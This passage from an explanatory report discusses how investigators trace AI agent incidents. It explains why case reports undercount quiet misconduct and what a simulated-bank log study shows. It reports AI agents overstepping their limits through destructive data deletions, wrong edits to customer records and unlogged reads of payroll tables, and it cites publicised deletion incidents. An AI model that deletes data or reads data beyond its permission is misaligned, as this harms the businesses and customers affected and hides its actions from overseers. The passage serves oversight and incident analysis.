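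A simple program did better than both models. It searched for the exact value and looked up the cited labels in the table. Without the table, it answered the citation question in 36 cases and left it unanswered in the 28 that required the table. It was right in every case. Even with the table, the models made between 12 and 16 errors on the citation question in each set of 64 cases. An investigator can use a program for exact matches like these and keep language models for questions that need interpretation.

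The same error could occur with database records. In the customer-support case, the port number connected the large query to the agent's script. If someone removed the port numbers before giving the logs to a model, the model might still name the script because it ran at about the right time. The answer would be correct, but the reader would not have the strongest evidence for it.

Yun and colleagues removed the tables on purpose, so their results don't show how often real logs lack such links. The cases come from only 13 tasks at one simulated bank, and no human investigators took part. Luna had also failed an earlier qualifying test, scoring 40 out of 48. Even with the table, an answer shows only which record the agent cited, not whether that record influenced its decision.

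### What case reports cannot show

An incident becomes a case report only if somebody notices it, finds enough evidence to describe it and makes it public. Dramatic deletions are therefore more likely to be reported than small changes or unauthorised reads. If an agent changes one customer's phone number to a wrong one, for example, the only visible effect may be a missed call.

Suppose there are 50 deletions and 50 unauthorised reads, and people discover and report 90% of the deletions but only 10% of the reads. The reports would cover 45 deletions and 5 reads, so deletions would make up 90% of the known cases but only half of the incidents.

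Publicity also affects which incidents become known. Lemkin and Crane both posted about their losses on X, and the heads of the companies involved responded. A business with a smaller audience might recover its data through customer support, or never recover it, without anyone else hearing. In ITPro's report on PocketOS, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point suggested that many more such incidents were happening unseen. That is plausible, but the report gives no figures, and Check Point sells security products.

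Case reports leave out incidents that left no trace. If an agent reads a payroll table through a connection that nobody logs, and no one later finds the data somewhere it shouldn't be, no one has a reason to investigate. Collecting more reports wouldn't show how often this happens, because each would describe an incident that left some trace.
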